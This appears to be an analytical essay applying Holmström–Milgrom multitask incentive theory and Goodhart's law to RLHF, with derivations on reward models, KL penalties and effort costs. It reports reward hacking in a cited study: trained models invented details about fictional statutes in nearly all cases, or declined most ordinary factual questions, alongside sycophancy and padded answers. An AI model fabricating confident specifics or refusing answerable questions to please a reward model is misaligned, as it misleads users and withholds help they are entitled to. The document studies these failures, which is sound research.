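# What multitask incentive theory predicts about RLHF that Goodhart's law does not

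## RLHF, Goodhart's law and the search for a distinguishing test

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and score responses accordingly. Further training then pushes the language model toward responses that score well. Developers use this method because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But the score is only a proxy for what people value, and training against it distorts answers in familiar ways, making them longer, more flattering or overconfident. People usually explain this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Multitask incentive theory, a part of the economics of contracts, studies a similar problem, in which an employee's pay depends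 on some parts of the job and not on others. It is more specific than Goodhart's law because it predicts which parts of the job will get too much attention and which too little. The question is whether it predicts anything about RLHF that Goodhart's law does not.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, report a case that shows the difficulty. They trained small language models against two reward models, one built on Qwen (Alibaba's family of open models) and one on Llama (Meta's). Each reward model picked the better response in 79.8% of test pairs, and neither could check a fact. Language models that trained against the Qwen-based one made things up. When the researchers asked about the provisions of the Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014, or about any of some 300 such fictions, these models supplied invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Language models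 that trained against the Llama-based one went the other way and stopped answering: they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions without an answer, typically with advice on how to look it up. (The contrast is a little less clean than it sounds. Before RLHF the language models already invented details 83% and 95% of the time, so most of the movement happened under the Llama-based reward model.)

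"Proxies get gamed" could not have predicted which group would show which fault. It is true of both outcomes, but it would also have been true if the groups had swapped faults or had both merely written longer answers. Wang, Du and colleagues instead offer an economic explanation, in which each language model produced what its own reward model rewarded, confident specifics in one case and displays of diligence in the other.

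### How RLHF works

The standard recipe has three steps, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers start with a model that has only learnt to continue text, so it may well follow "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. They first train it on example questions and answers, around 10,000 in the InstructGPT recipe, until it replies to questions. The result is the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever selects the action. Here it is the language model, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

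Next comes the reward model. The policy writes two responses to the same prompt and a person marks the better one (InstructGPT's builders used 33,000 prompts at this stage). Many developers now let another AI model do the marking, and Wang, Du and colleagues did so too. Developers then fit a scoring function $r(x,y)$ to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In it, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

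$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices in the data come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

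where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.

This loss has no term for truth, tone or length. A quality affects the score only to the extent that it helped predict which response won, and it may have helped because people value it or because it tends to accompany something they value. In economic terms, the price of a quality is how much the reward rises when a response has one more unit of that quality and is otherwise unchanged.

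Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it ranks as the judge did. Reward models that reward very different qualities can have the same accuracy, because two models that each misrank 202 pairs in 1,000 may misrank different ones. A blind spot also barely lowers accuracy if the test set has few pairs that expose it, and the prompts that Wang, Du and colleagues used for training and testing rarely contain questions without an answer. Their result fits with three earlier studies, cited in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily yield stronger language models.

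In the last step the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake this would carry the policy anywhere the score happened to be high, including to gibberish. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

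The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the responses that the trained policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

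This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by its reward. At $\beta = 0.5$, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by $e^2$, about 7. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the strength of the reweighting depends on the scale of the reward divided by $\beta$, a ratio we can call "optimisation pressure". Real training runs may not reach this optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of change than to the finished model.

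Best-of-n sampling produces a milder version of the same effect without any training. The reference policy writes $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Because the policy never changes, best-of-n shows which responses the reward model scores highly, separately from anything a policy might learn to exploit. It also stays close to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, a bound that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) study in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. For 256 samples the bound is about 4.5 nats. The trained policies of Wang, Du and colleagues ended between 112 and 261 nats from their starting points, and by the same formula best-of-n would need at least about $10^{49}$ samples to reach even 112 nats. Findings from best-of-n may therefore not hold for a full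 training run, which optimises much harder.

### Goodhart's law in its general form

The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark concerned statistical regularities, which he expected to collapse once somebody leaned on them for purposes of control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, put the version for language models in terms of a gap. Write $r^{*}(x,y)$ for the true quality of a response, which nobody observes, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy reward. Then the gap is

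$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

Early in training, proxy reward correlates with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy toward kinds of response that the reward model's training data barely covered. On those responses, the proxy no longer tracks quality, and the score depends mostly on surface features that used to accompany it. The survey extends this account to AI judges and to programs that check a final answer, so it does not treat the problem as specific to human feedback.

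In this form, Goodhart's law predicts that as optimisation pressure rises, proxy reward should keep climbing while true quality levels off or falls. Lambert describes this pattern as a recurring one in RLHF training. But the economic theory also predicts that true quality will suffer under rising pressure, at least where the qualities that earn reward compete with those that do not, so observing the pattern again favours neither account. The gap between proxy reward and true quality is also a single number, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether the next model will invent statutes or refuse to name a capital city. Sharper variants of Goodhart's law do describe particular mechanisms, and a fair comparison has to include them.

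### The teacher and the bonus

The standard example of multitask incentive theory is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. A school wants pupils who are curious and can do arithmetic, but the test measures only arithmetic. If the school offers a bonus for scores, the teacher spends more of the week drilling arithmetic and less of it encouraging curiosity, even though the bonus doesn't penalize curiosity. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave this reasoning its general form in 1991. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), which applies it to AI systems, summarizes the core result as a shift of effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Whether the bonus harms curiosity depends on whether the two tasks are substitutes or complements, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines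 by whether effort on one task raises or lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other. If pupils who can calculate are easier to interest in a puzzle, the bonus may leave the class more curious than before. Noise also matters. If examiners mark erratically, the bonus depends partly on luck, and a school with a cautious teacher does better to keep it small.

Anyone who applies multitask incentive theory to RLHF has to specify what corresponds to the teacher's hours, because a language model has no working week to divide among tasks. The theory's predictions about RLHF are only as reliable as that correspondence.

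### What a distinguishing prediction needs

A prediction distinguishes multitask incentive theory from Goodhart's law only if it meets two conditions. It must name a quantity that an experimenter can vary, such as the weight the reward gives to one quality or the noise in that quality's labels. Goodhart's law must also either predict a different result from that change or make no prediction about it. If it predicts a different result, the experiment counts against one of the accounts. If it makes no prediction, a success shows that the economic theory is more informative, but doesn't show that Goodhart's law is false.

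Many claims fail this test. Wang and Huang derive sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and padded answers from their model, which they present as a way to forecast the direction of distortion for each quality before release. But other researchers had already documented both faults, and both fit Goodhart's law equally well. The Qwen and Llama experiment does better, because the researchers changed the reward model, kept its accuracy fixed, and saw the fault change. It suggests the prediction that, with accuracy and pressure equal, a policy distorts toward whatever its own reward model rewards. This is a prediction only if somebody measures how much the reward model rewards each quality independently of the trained policy's behaviour, because inferring those rewards from that behaviour makes the claim true by construction.

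Even with rewards measured properly, this prediction may not need much economics. Someone who inspects a reward model and finds that confident detail earns extra points can expect more confident detail without a theory of contracts. Predictions about qualities whose own reward has not changed are more telling. Suppose a developer cuts the reward for length and changes nothing else, and factual accuracy earns no reward before or after. The economic theory predicts that accuracy will rise if length and accuracy are substitutes and fall if they are complements. The generic form of Goodhart's law does not predict whether accuracy will rise or fall.

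Several kinds of evidence bear on these predictions, each with different limits. In rating datasets, people or models score the same response separately for accuracy, clarity and other qualities. These scores can show how noisy the ratings of each quality are and which qualities rise together, but they involve no training, so they provide inputs to the theory without testing its conclusions. Probes of reward models change one quality in a response and record how the score changes. They can show how much the reward model rewards each quality, but not whether a policy trained on those rewards will respond to them.

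Controlled training runs come closest to a direct test, since the experimenter can vary either the optimisation pressure or what the reward model rewards and observe how the policy responds. Cost keeps many of them small (Wang, Du and colleagues worked with models of one to two billion parameters). "True quality" in such runs often means a gold reward, the score of a stronger reward model, which may have its own blind spots. Response length is a helpful special case because it can be measured by counting words, without a judge. Human raters can check a gold reward, but they may also be why the reward model weights some features oddly, if raters in a hurry give higher scores for whatever is quickest to see. Deployed systems show what happens at full scale and with real users, but a developer who releases a new version has usually changed many things at once, and outsiders can seldom trace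 a fault to the weight the reward model gives any one feature.

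## The multitask model of Holmström and Milgrom

Theories of incentives at the time had trouble explaining why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage, even where the employer could measure results and pay for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, developed the theory behind the teacher's bonus to explain this. They argued that most jobs have several parts, so a bonus for one part also changes how much attention the worker gives to the others.

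### How the worker responds to pay

An employer hires a worker who divides effort among $n$ tasks. Write the efforts as $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$. They cost the worker $C(t)$ in money terms and bring the employer a benefit $B(t)$. The cost function is strictly convex, so each further unit of effort on a task costs more than the one before. The employer cannot see effort. She sees one measurement for each task,

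$$x = t + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. (Here $x$ is a list of measured results, not a prompt.) She pays a wage that is linear in the measurements, $w = w_0 + \alpha^{\top}x$. The slope $\alpha_i$ is the extra pay for one more measured unit of task $i$. It corresponds to the price of a quality in a reward model, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also call the slopes "prices".

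With $\rho$ for the worker's aversion to risk, the contract is worth

$$w_0 + \alpha^{\top}t - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\alpha^{\top}\Sigma\,\alpha$$

to him. The last term is a discount for luck, since a cautious worker would give up some average pay for a steadier income.

The worker chooses $t$ to make this sum as large as possible. Neither $w_0$ nor the discount for luck contains $t$, so the best choice satisfies

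$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_i} \quad \text{for every task } i.$$

The agent adds effort to each task until the burden of another unit equals what it earns him. On an unpaid task extra effort earns nothing, so he stops where it would start to be a burden. He may still put in some effort, because Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do some work for its own sake. Without this assumption, he would put no effort into an unpaid task, so paying him for other tasks could not draw effort away from it.

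Differentiating the condition shows how effort moves when pay does. Write $C_{ij}$ for the second derivative of cost with respect to tasks $i$ and $j$. The table of responses is the inverse of the matrix of these derivatives, and for two tasks it is

$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial \alpha} = [C_{ij}]^{-1} = \frac{1}{C_{11}C_{22}-C_{12}^2}\begin{pmatrix} C_{22} & -C_{12} \\ -C_{12} & C_{11} \end{pmatrix}.$$

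Convexity makes the denominator and the diagonal entries positive, so a higher price for a task always brings more of that task. Its effect on the other task has the opposite sign to $C_{12}$, so it reduces a substitute ($C_{12} > 0$) and increases a complement ($C_{12} < 0$). The muting prediction follows from this, because cutting the price for one task increases an unpaid substitute and reduces an unpaid complement.

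The two off-diagonal entries are equal because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Raising the price of arithmetic by one unit therefore changes curiosity by as much as raising the price of curiosity by one unit would change arithmetic. Few people would guess this symmetry from the teacher's story.

With more than two tasks, the effect of one task's price on effort at another can depend on the remaining tasks as well. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 are substitutes, tasks 2 and 3 are substitutes, and tasks 1 and 3 have no direct connection. Set each $C_{ii}$ to 1 and the two non-zero cross terms to 0.5. A unit rise in the price of task 1 then changes the three efforts by +1.5, −1 and +0.5. Effort on task 3 rises because effort on task 2, which competes with it, falls. A written answer has many more than three qualities, so an experimenter who checks only whether two of them compete could get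 the sign of a cross effect wrong.

### What the employer should pay

The employer knows how the worker will respond and picks slopes accordingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom have her maximise the joint surplus, which is the benefit minus the cost of effort minus the discount for luck. Their equation 5 gives the result:

$$\alpha = \big(I + \rho\,[C_{ij}]\,\Sigma\big)^{-1} B' \tag{5}$$

The vector $B'$ lists the extra benefit $B_i$ from one more unit of each task $i$. If the tasks don't affect each other's cost and their noise is uncorrelated, the formula splits into a separate equation for each task, $\alpha_i = B_i/(1 + \rho\, C_{ii}\,\sigma_i^2)$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the noise on task $i$. Pay falls further below the full value $B_i$ when the measurement is noisier, the worker is more risk-averse, or he responds less to incentives.

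The teacher is a special case with two tasks. The school can test arithmetic ($t_1$), but it has no measure of curiosity ($t_2$) at all, which Holmstrom and Milgrom represent as infinite noise. The best bonus for arithmetic is then

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + \rho\,\sigma_1^2\,\big(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\big)} \tag{7}$$

The numerator is the value of an extra unit of arithmetic minus the value of the curiosity that it displaces.

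For example, suppose the school values a unit of either at 1, so $B_1 = B_2 = 1$, and that $C_{11} = C_{22} = 1$ and $\rho\sigma_1^2 = 1$. If the tasks are substitutes with $C_{12} = 0.5$, the numerator is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, the denominator is $1 + 0.75 = 1.75$, and the best bonus is about 0.29. If they are complements with $C_{12} = -0.5$, the numerator rises to 1.5, the denominator stays the same, and the best bonus triples to about 0.86. The effort columns show changes relative to a school that pays no bonus.

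| Arithmetic and curiosity | $C_{12}$ | Best bonus | Arithmetic effort | Curiosity effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| Unconnected | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 0.86 | +1.14 | +0.57 |

Curiosity falls in the first row even though the school has set the best possible bonus. The school accepts the loss because the gain in arithmetic is worth more. Suppose instead that curiosity is worth 3 and the tasks are substitutes. The numerator turns negative, so under the formula the school should fine the teacher for good scores. But a teacher can usually lower scores without effort, and a fine would encourage the teacher to do so. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that in such cases the best bonus can be zero even when the test is perfectly reliable.

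### The agent's half and the principal's half

The literature calls the employer the "principal" and the worker the "agent". The agent's half of the theory describes what a worker does at given slopes. Its two parts are the condition that slope equals marginal cost and the response matrix, and noise appears in neither. If an examination board starts to mark erratically and the school doesn't change the bonus, the teacher likes the contract less but teaches exactly as before. Noise changes the teaching only if the school reacts by cutting the bonus. The principal's half of the theory, equations 5 and 7, describes that reaction.

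Wang and Huang summarize the theory as a shift of effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. In the model, this shift happens only because the employer pays little for what she measures badly. The worker responds to the pay, regardless of how good the measurement is.

Nobody in RLHF solves the principal's problem. A reward model's incentive weights come from a statistical fit to people's choices, not from weighing noisy labels against a language model's risk aversion. Developers do choose some things directly, such as the strength of the KL penalty or a deduction for length, but they don't use equation 5 to do so. The agent's half can therefore carry over to RLHF, provided that something in a language model corresponds to $C$. The principal's half may be good advice for a developer, but it doesn't describe reward models. Noisy labels may still lower an incentive weight through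 the statistical fit, but this is a different mechanism from an employer choosing weaker incentives to limit an agent's risk.

The evidence for the principal's half of the model is mixed even among firms. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) describes the standard test, which checks whether firms tie pay less closely to results in more uncertain environments. Studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchises have not reliably found that they do, and some have found the reverse. These findings don't count against the agent's half, because workers will respond to the slopes a firm chooses, whatever its reasons for choosing them.

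Several remedies from the economic literature also belong to the principal's half, and borrowing them requires care. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier for him and concentrates on it. The employer can hide which task will earn the higher rate, so that a cautious worker hedges by doing some of each. But this fails if the worker is not cautious enough. RLHF maximises average reward, so a developer who drew the weights at random, independently of the responses, would get the same objective as one who trained on the average weights.

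In *Misaligned agents*, Chaigneau (2026) models firms that choose whom to hire as well as how to pay them. A firm does best to hire a manager who already cares about whatever it measures badly, because it can then tie pay strongly to what it measures well. Chaigneau uses this to explain why some companies with environmental and social commitments hire chief executives who share those commitments but barely tie their pay to meeting them.

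### Why a fixed wage can be best

The best-known result of the 1991 paper concerns home renovation. A homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not whether he is courteous or attends to detail. Renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for punctuality, though delays are common and unpleasant. Holmström and Milgrom give a short proof that omitting this bonus can be the best policy.

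Holmström and Milgrom assume that the contractor cares only about his total hours, not how he divides them between tasks, and that he is content to work up to some limit, say 40 hours a week, without extra pay. On a fixed wage he works 40 hours and follows the homeowner's wishes, perhaps spending 25 hours on careful work and 15 on speed. If she adds even a small bonus for finishing early, an hour spent on speed earns him something extra and an hour of care doesn't, so he spends no time on care. The model assumes that a job done with no care is worthless to the homeowner, so she gets nothing for her money. A fine for speed does no better, because he then spends no time on speed and works fewer hours in total.

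This is an extreme case. It relies on tasks that are perfect substitutes and on a worker who is indifferent until somebody pays him. With the smoother costs of the teacher example, a small bonus shifts effort only a little, so rewarding a measurable quality won't necessarily destroy the unmeasured ones. In the model, neglect is worst when a worker can move effort between two tasks at no cost to himself.

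The fixed wage is best here even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This matters for RLHF because nothing in its objective makes a language model risk-averse. Holmstrom and Milgrom state that risk aversion "is not essential" to their analysis. If the employer could observe the benefit itself, she could give all of it to a risk-neutral worker, who would then want what she wants. When she can't observe it well enough, she has to base pay on a proxy, and even a risk-neutral worker will misdirect effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom credit this point to the economist George Baker, who published his model in 1992.

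Equation 7 also shows this. When $\rho = 0$, the denominator becomes 1 but the subtraction in the numerator remains, so the school still has to account for displaced curiosity.

Holmström and Milgrom add, in a footnote, a variant that is closer to reward hacking. In it, measurement has no noise, but the worker can spend effort manipulating the measure. The employer then balances real work against wasted manipulation, and for a suitable cost of manipulation, the best slopes are the same as in the noisy model. An observer therefore can't tell from a low slope alone whether it reflects noise or the fear of gaming.

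### Congruity

The teacher's school pays for one task and not the other. A performance measure can also cover every task but weight them in the wrong proportions. Feltham and Xie (1994) studied this more general mismatch, as did Baker (2002) in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. Baker reduced the quality of a performance measure to two numbers, its distortion and its risk. Budde (2006) derives distortion as an angle in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*.

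Let the vector $v$ list what a unit of each task is worth to the employer, and let $p$ list how much credit the measure gives for it. The employer pays $s$ per unit of credit. If the tasks don't interact and cost $\tfrac12 t^{\top}t$, the worker chooses $t = s\,p$. He supplies effort in the proportions that the measure rewards, whatever the employer values, and $s$ affects only the amount. For a worker indifferent to risk, the best choice of $s$ yields this share of the surplus that the employer could have had by dictating effort:

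$$\frac{(v^{\top}p)^2}{(v^{\top}v)(p^{\top}p)} = \cos^2\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $p$. Economists call this alignment "congruity".

An editor might value accuracy and care nothing for length, but pay a bonus that gives equal credit for both. Then $v = (1, 0)$ and $p = (1, 1)$, the angle between them is 45 degrees, and the scheme achieves at best half of the possible surplus, which it reaches only at $s = 0.5$. At $s = 1$, the cost of the unwanted length cancels the net gain from accuracy, and any stronger bonus leaves the parties worse off than no bonus at all. Congruity thus describes the best a skewed measure can do when the employer sets the strength of the bonus well.

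Budde's own contribution is to show that the angle between $v$ and $p$ can mislead. When tasks interact, the response matrix $R = [C_{ij}]^{-1}$ enters the formula:

$$\frac{(v^{\top}R\,p)^2}{(v^{\top}R\,v)(p^{\top}R\,p)}$$

In his example, with the same $v$ and $p$ and two tasks that are complements, the share rises from one half to three quarters. Work on the second task now makes the first one easier, so some of the apparent waste is useful. If the tasks are instead substitutes of the same strength, the share falls to one quarter. The gap between what is valued and what is paid for is the same in all three cases. Likewise, we could infer little about the damage from a list of the qualities a reward model rewards too much or too little until we knew which qualities help or hinder one another.

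### An experiment in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tested the agent's half of the model on 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China. The workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Their managers recorded how much each person produced but checked at most 5% of the goods and didn't trace faults back to individuals. To measure each worker's quality, the researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every unit and noted who had made it.

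A session usually lasted three days. Everyone worked as normal on the first day. On the second, a random half received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, and the others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups swapped on the third day. The target was about one standard deviation above average output, and the bonus came to roughly 40% of base pay.

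Compared with the first day, output rose by 25.6% under the bonus and by 9.4% under the encouraging letter. Average defect rates were 0.9% on the first day, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. Hong and colleagues report a larger effect than these averages show, from a regression that compares each worker's results under different conditions. In it, the bonus raised the defect rate by 72.4% relative to the letter. The regression uses the logarithm of the defect rate, and because about a quarter of the hours had no defects, they had to add a tiny constant before taking logs. They say that the results hold for other constants, but percentages obtained this way deserve some caution, and the difference between the two raw averages falls just short of the usual 5% significance level. Quality clearly did not collapse, and even after subtracting defective work, workers produced more with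 the bonus than without it.

The effect also depended on how workers were normally paid. Among those on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0% compared with the letter. Among those already on piece rates, output rose by 3.7%, and defects did not rise significantly. The abstract of the published version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), includes this restriction. The model can accommodate it, since the response matrix depends on where the worker starts. Someone who is already hurrying may find it very hard to speed up further. But this comparison is weaker than the one between bonus and letter, because the factories, not the researchers, had decided who was on which kind of wage, and the tasks also differed.

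Some other field studies have not found this trade-off. According to Hong and colleagues, bonuses for teachers in Kenya and India improved the rewarded results without harming the others, contrary to what critics of test-based pay would expect. An earlier experiment in one of the same Fujian factories also found no trade-off, on a job where managers could observe quality. Hong and colleagues suggest that workers maintain quality they aren't paid for when they know somebody is watching, because they expect to keep working for the same employer. If so, the simple model describes people best when nobody can observe the neglected task.

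The experiment also does not test the theory's most distinctive predictions. Hong and colleagues assumed from the start that speed and care were substitutes, and they did not measure $C_{12}$ separately. If the defect rate had fallen, an economist could have kept the theory by calling speed and care complements. They also did not pay workers for quality, so their data cannot show whether rewarding care would have slowed the workers by the amount that symmetry requires.

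## What plays the role of effort cost in a language model

The agent's half of the multitask model applies to RLHF only if something in a language model makes one quality harder or easier to supply as another increases. A fixed budget of tokens or computation could do this, as could the KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward for departing from the reference policy. The training process, which reinforces some behaviours much more readily than others, is a less clear-cut candidate. Fatigue can't play this role, since a model does not tire and needs no more computation for a polite sentence than for a rude one of the same length.

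### A fixed budget of tokens or computation

Wang and Huang treat computation as the scarce resource. Four of their axioms are that quality has $N$ dimensions, that evaluation covers only $K$ of them, that the agent responds to evaluation, and that its resources are finite. A fifth, about agents that use tools, is not used in the results below. The agent divides a budget $B$ into efforts $e_1, \dots, e_N$. Quality on each dimension depends only on the effort spent there, $q_i = g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns.

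A response is worth $\sum_i w_i q_i$ to the designer. The agent instead maximises $\sum_i \tilde w_i q_i$, with the effective weights

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is the weight that the evaluation gives to quality $i$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation and not the designer's own goals. Wang and Huang do not claim that a language model performs this calculation, only that it behaves as if it did.

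Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 compares the agent's efforts with the division of the same budget that maximises the designer's true value. Qualities outside the evaluation never get more effort than they would at this optimum, and the total value is lower. To predict whether each quality gets too much or too little effort, they define an index $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$. Their Corollary 1(b) states that if all qualities have the same production function, an evaluated quality gets too much effort exactly when $D_i$ exceeds 1. They propose computing the index before release by differentiating the reward model and asking experts or users for the true weights.

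Proposition 1 holds, but Corollary 1(b) does not. Suppose every production function is the square root of effort and every true weight is 1. Let $\lambda = 0.5$, and let the evaluation give weights of 10 and 1.2 to the first two qualities and ignore the third. The effective weights are then 5.5, 1.1 and 0.5. With square roots, the agent splits its budget in proportion to the squares of these weights.

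| Quality | True weight | Effective weight | $D$ | Share of budget at the optimum | Share the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 33% | 95% |
| Second | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 33% | 4% |
| Third (not evaluated) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 1% |

The evaluation gives too much weight to the second quality, whose index is above 1, yet the agent puts almost no effort into it. Effort depends on how a quality's effective weight compares with the others, and the first quality's is five times as large. The proof derives the ranking of efforts within the agent's own problem and then assumes that the comparison with the optimum follows immediately. It does not, because an extra unit of budget has a different value in each problem. The correct threshold for $D_i$ is the ratio of those two values, which is about 3.25 here. In this model, the quality with the highest index gets too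 much effort and the one with the lowest gets too little, but those in between can get too much or too little.

Another limitation of the budget model for RLHF is that it assumes all qualities are substitutes. Each quality depends only on its own effort and total effort is fixed, so a higher weight on one quality takes effort from all the others. The model could therefore never predict that rewarding length improves accuracy. Wang and Huang acknowledge that careful reasoning might make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They expect such links to weaken the neglect without removing it, but their proofs do not include these links.

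Proposition 1 also refers to an optimum that nobody can observe. An experimenter can compare a model before and after training, but a quality that improved throughout training could still count as neglected by this standard if it improved less than it ideally would have. The paper reports no experiments and leaves tests that vary the budget, the number of tools and the reward weights to future work.

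It also isn't clear that the budget binds. In one set of runs by Wang, Du and colleagues, average responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens, so the policy could add material without removing any. A budget fits better when developers impose a hard length limit, because adding a warning may then mean leaving out an example. The ordinary RLHF objective already contains a different cost, which has a known formula.

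### Divergence from the reference policy

For a fixed prompt, the policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is the reweighted reference policy, $\pi^{*}(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Put this in place of the reward in the objective, and for any policy $\pi$ it becomes

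$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree. The only maximum is therefore at $\pi = \pi^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this result and several of those below from one short identity.

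Next, describe each response by its qualities $q_1(y), \dots, q_n(y)$, and suppose that the reward is linear in them, $r(y) = \sum_i p_i\,q_i(y)$, where $p_i$ is the price of quality $i$. Write $m_i$ for the average of quality $i$ over the policy's responses. Many policies share the same averages $m$, and the relevant cost is that of the cheapest one:

$$C(m) = \beta \min_{\pi}\big\{ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q] = m \big\}.$$

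RLHF then amounts to choosing the averages $m_i$ that maximise $\sum_i p_i m_i - C(m)$, so at the optimum $p_i = \partial C/\partial m_i$. This is the worker's condition from Holmström and Milgrom, with the average of each quality in place of effort.

Dymetman shows that the cheapest policy with given averages has the form $\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda\cdot q(y)}$ for some list of numbers $\lambda$ (unrelated to Wang and Huang's), one for each quality. If $A(\lambda)$ is the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda\cdot q}$ over the reference policy's responses, then

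$$C(m) = \beta\,\big(\lambda\cdot m - A(\lambda)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial A}{\partial \lambda_i} = m_i.$$

It follows that $\partial C/\partial m_i = \beta\lambda_i$. To find the second derivatives, note that raising $\lambda_j$ slightly increases the probability of each response in proportion to how far its $q_j$ lies above average. This changes the average of $q_i$ by

$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial \lambda_j} = \mathbb{E}[q_i q_j] - \mathbb{E}[q_i]\,\mathbb{E}[q_j] = \mathrm{Cov}(q_i, q_j).$$

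Write $V$ for the matrix of these covariances. The table of second derivatives of the cost, and the response matrix that is its inverse, are

$$[C_{ij}] = \beta\,V^{-1}, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial p} = \frac{V}{\beta}.$$

So $C$ is convex, as the economic model requires. For two qualities with variances $v_{11}$ and $v_{22}$ and covariance $v_{12}$, the cross term is

$$C_{12} = \frac{-\beta\,v_{12}}{v_{11}v_{22} - v_{12}^2}.$$

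The interaction term in the effort cost has the opposite sign to the covariance between two qualities of the model's responses, so qualities that rise together are complements and qualities that trade off are substitutes. If the more detailed answers that the model already writes to a question also tend to be more accurate, shifting probability toward detailed answers raises accuracy too.

The reference policy also takes the place of Holmström and Milgrom's assumption that people do some work for its own sake. The effort cost is lowest when the average level of each quality matches the reference policy's, so a quality that isn't rewarded starts at its level before RLHF, and training can lower it as well as raise it. The more a quality varies from one response to the next, the lower the effort cost of changing it.

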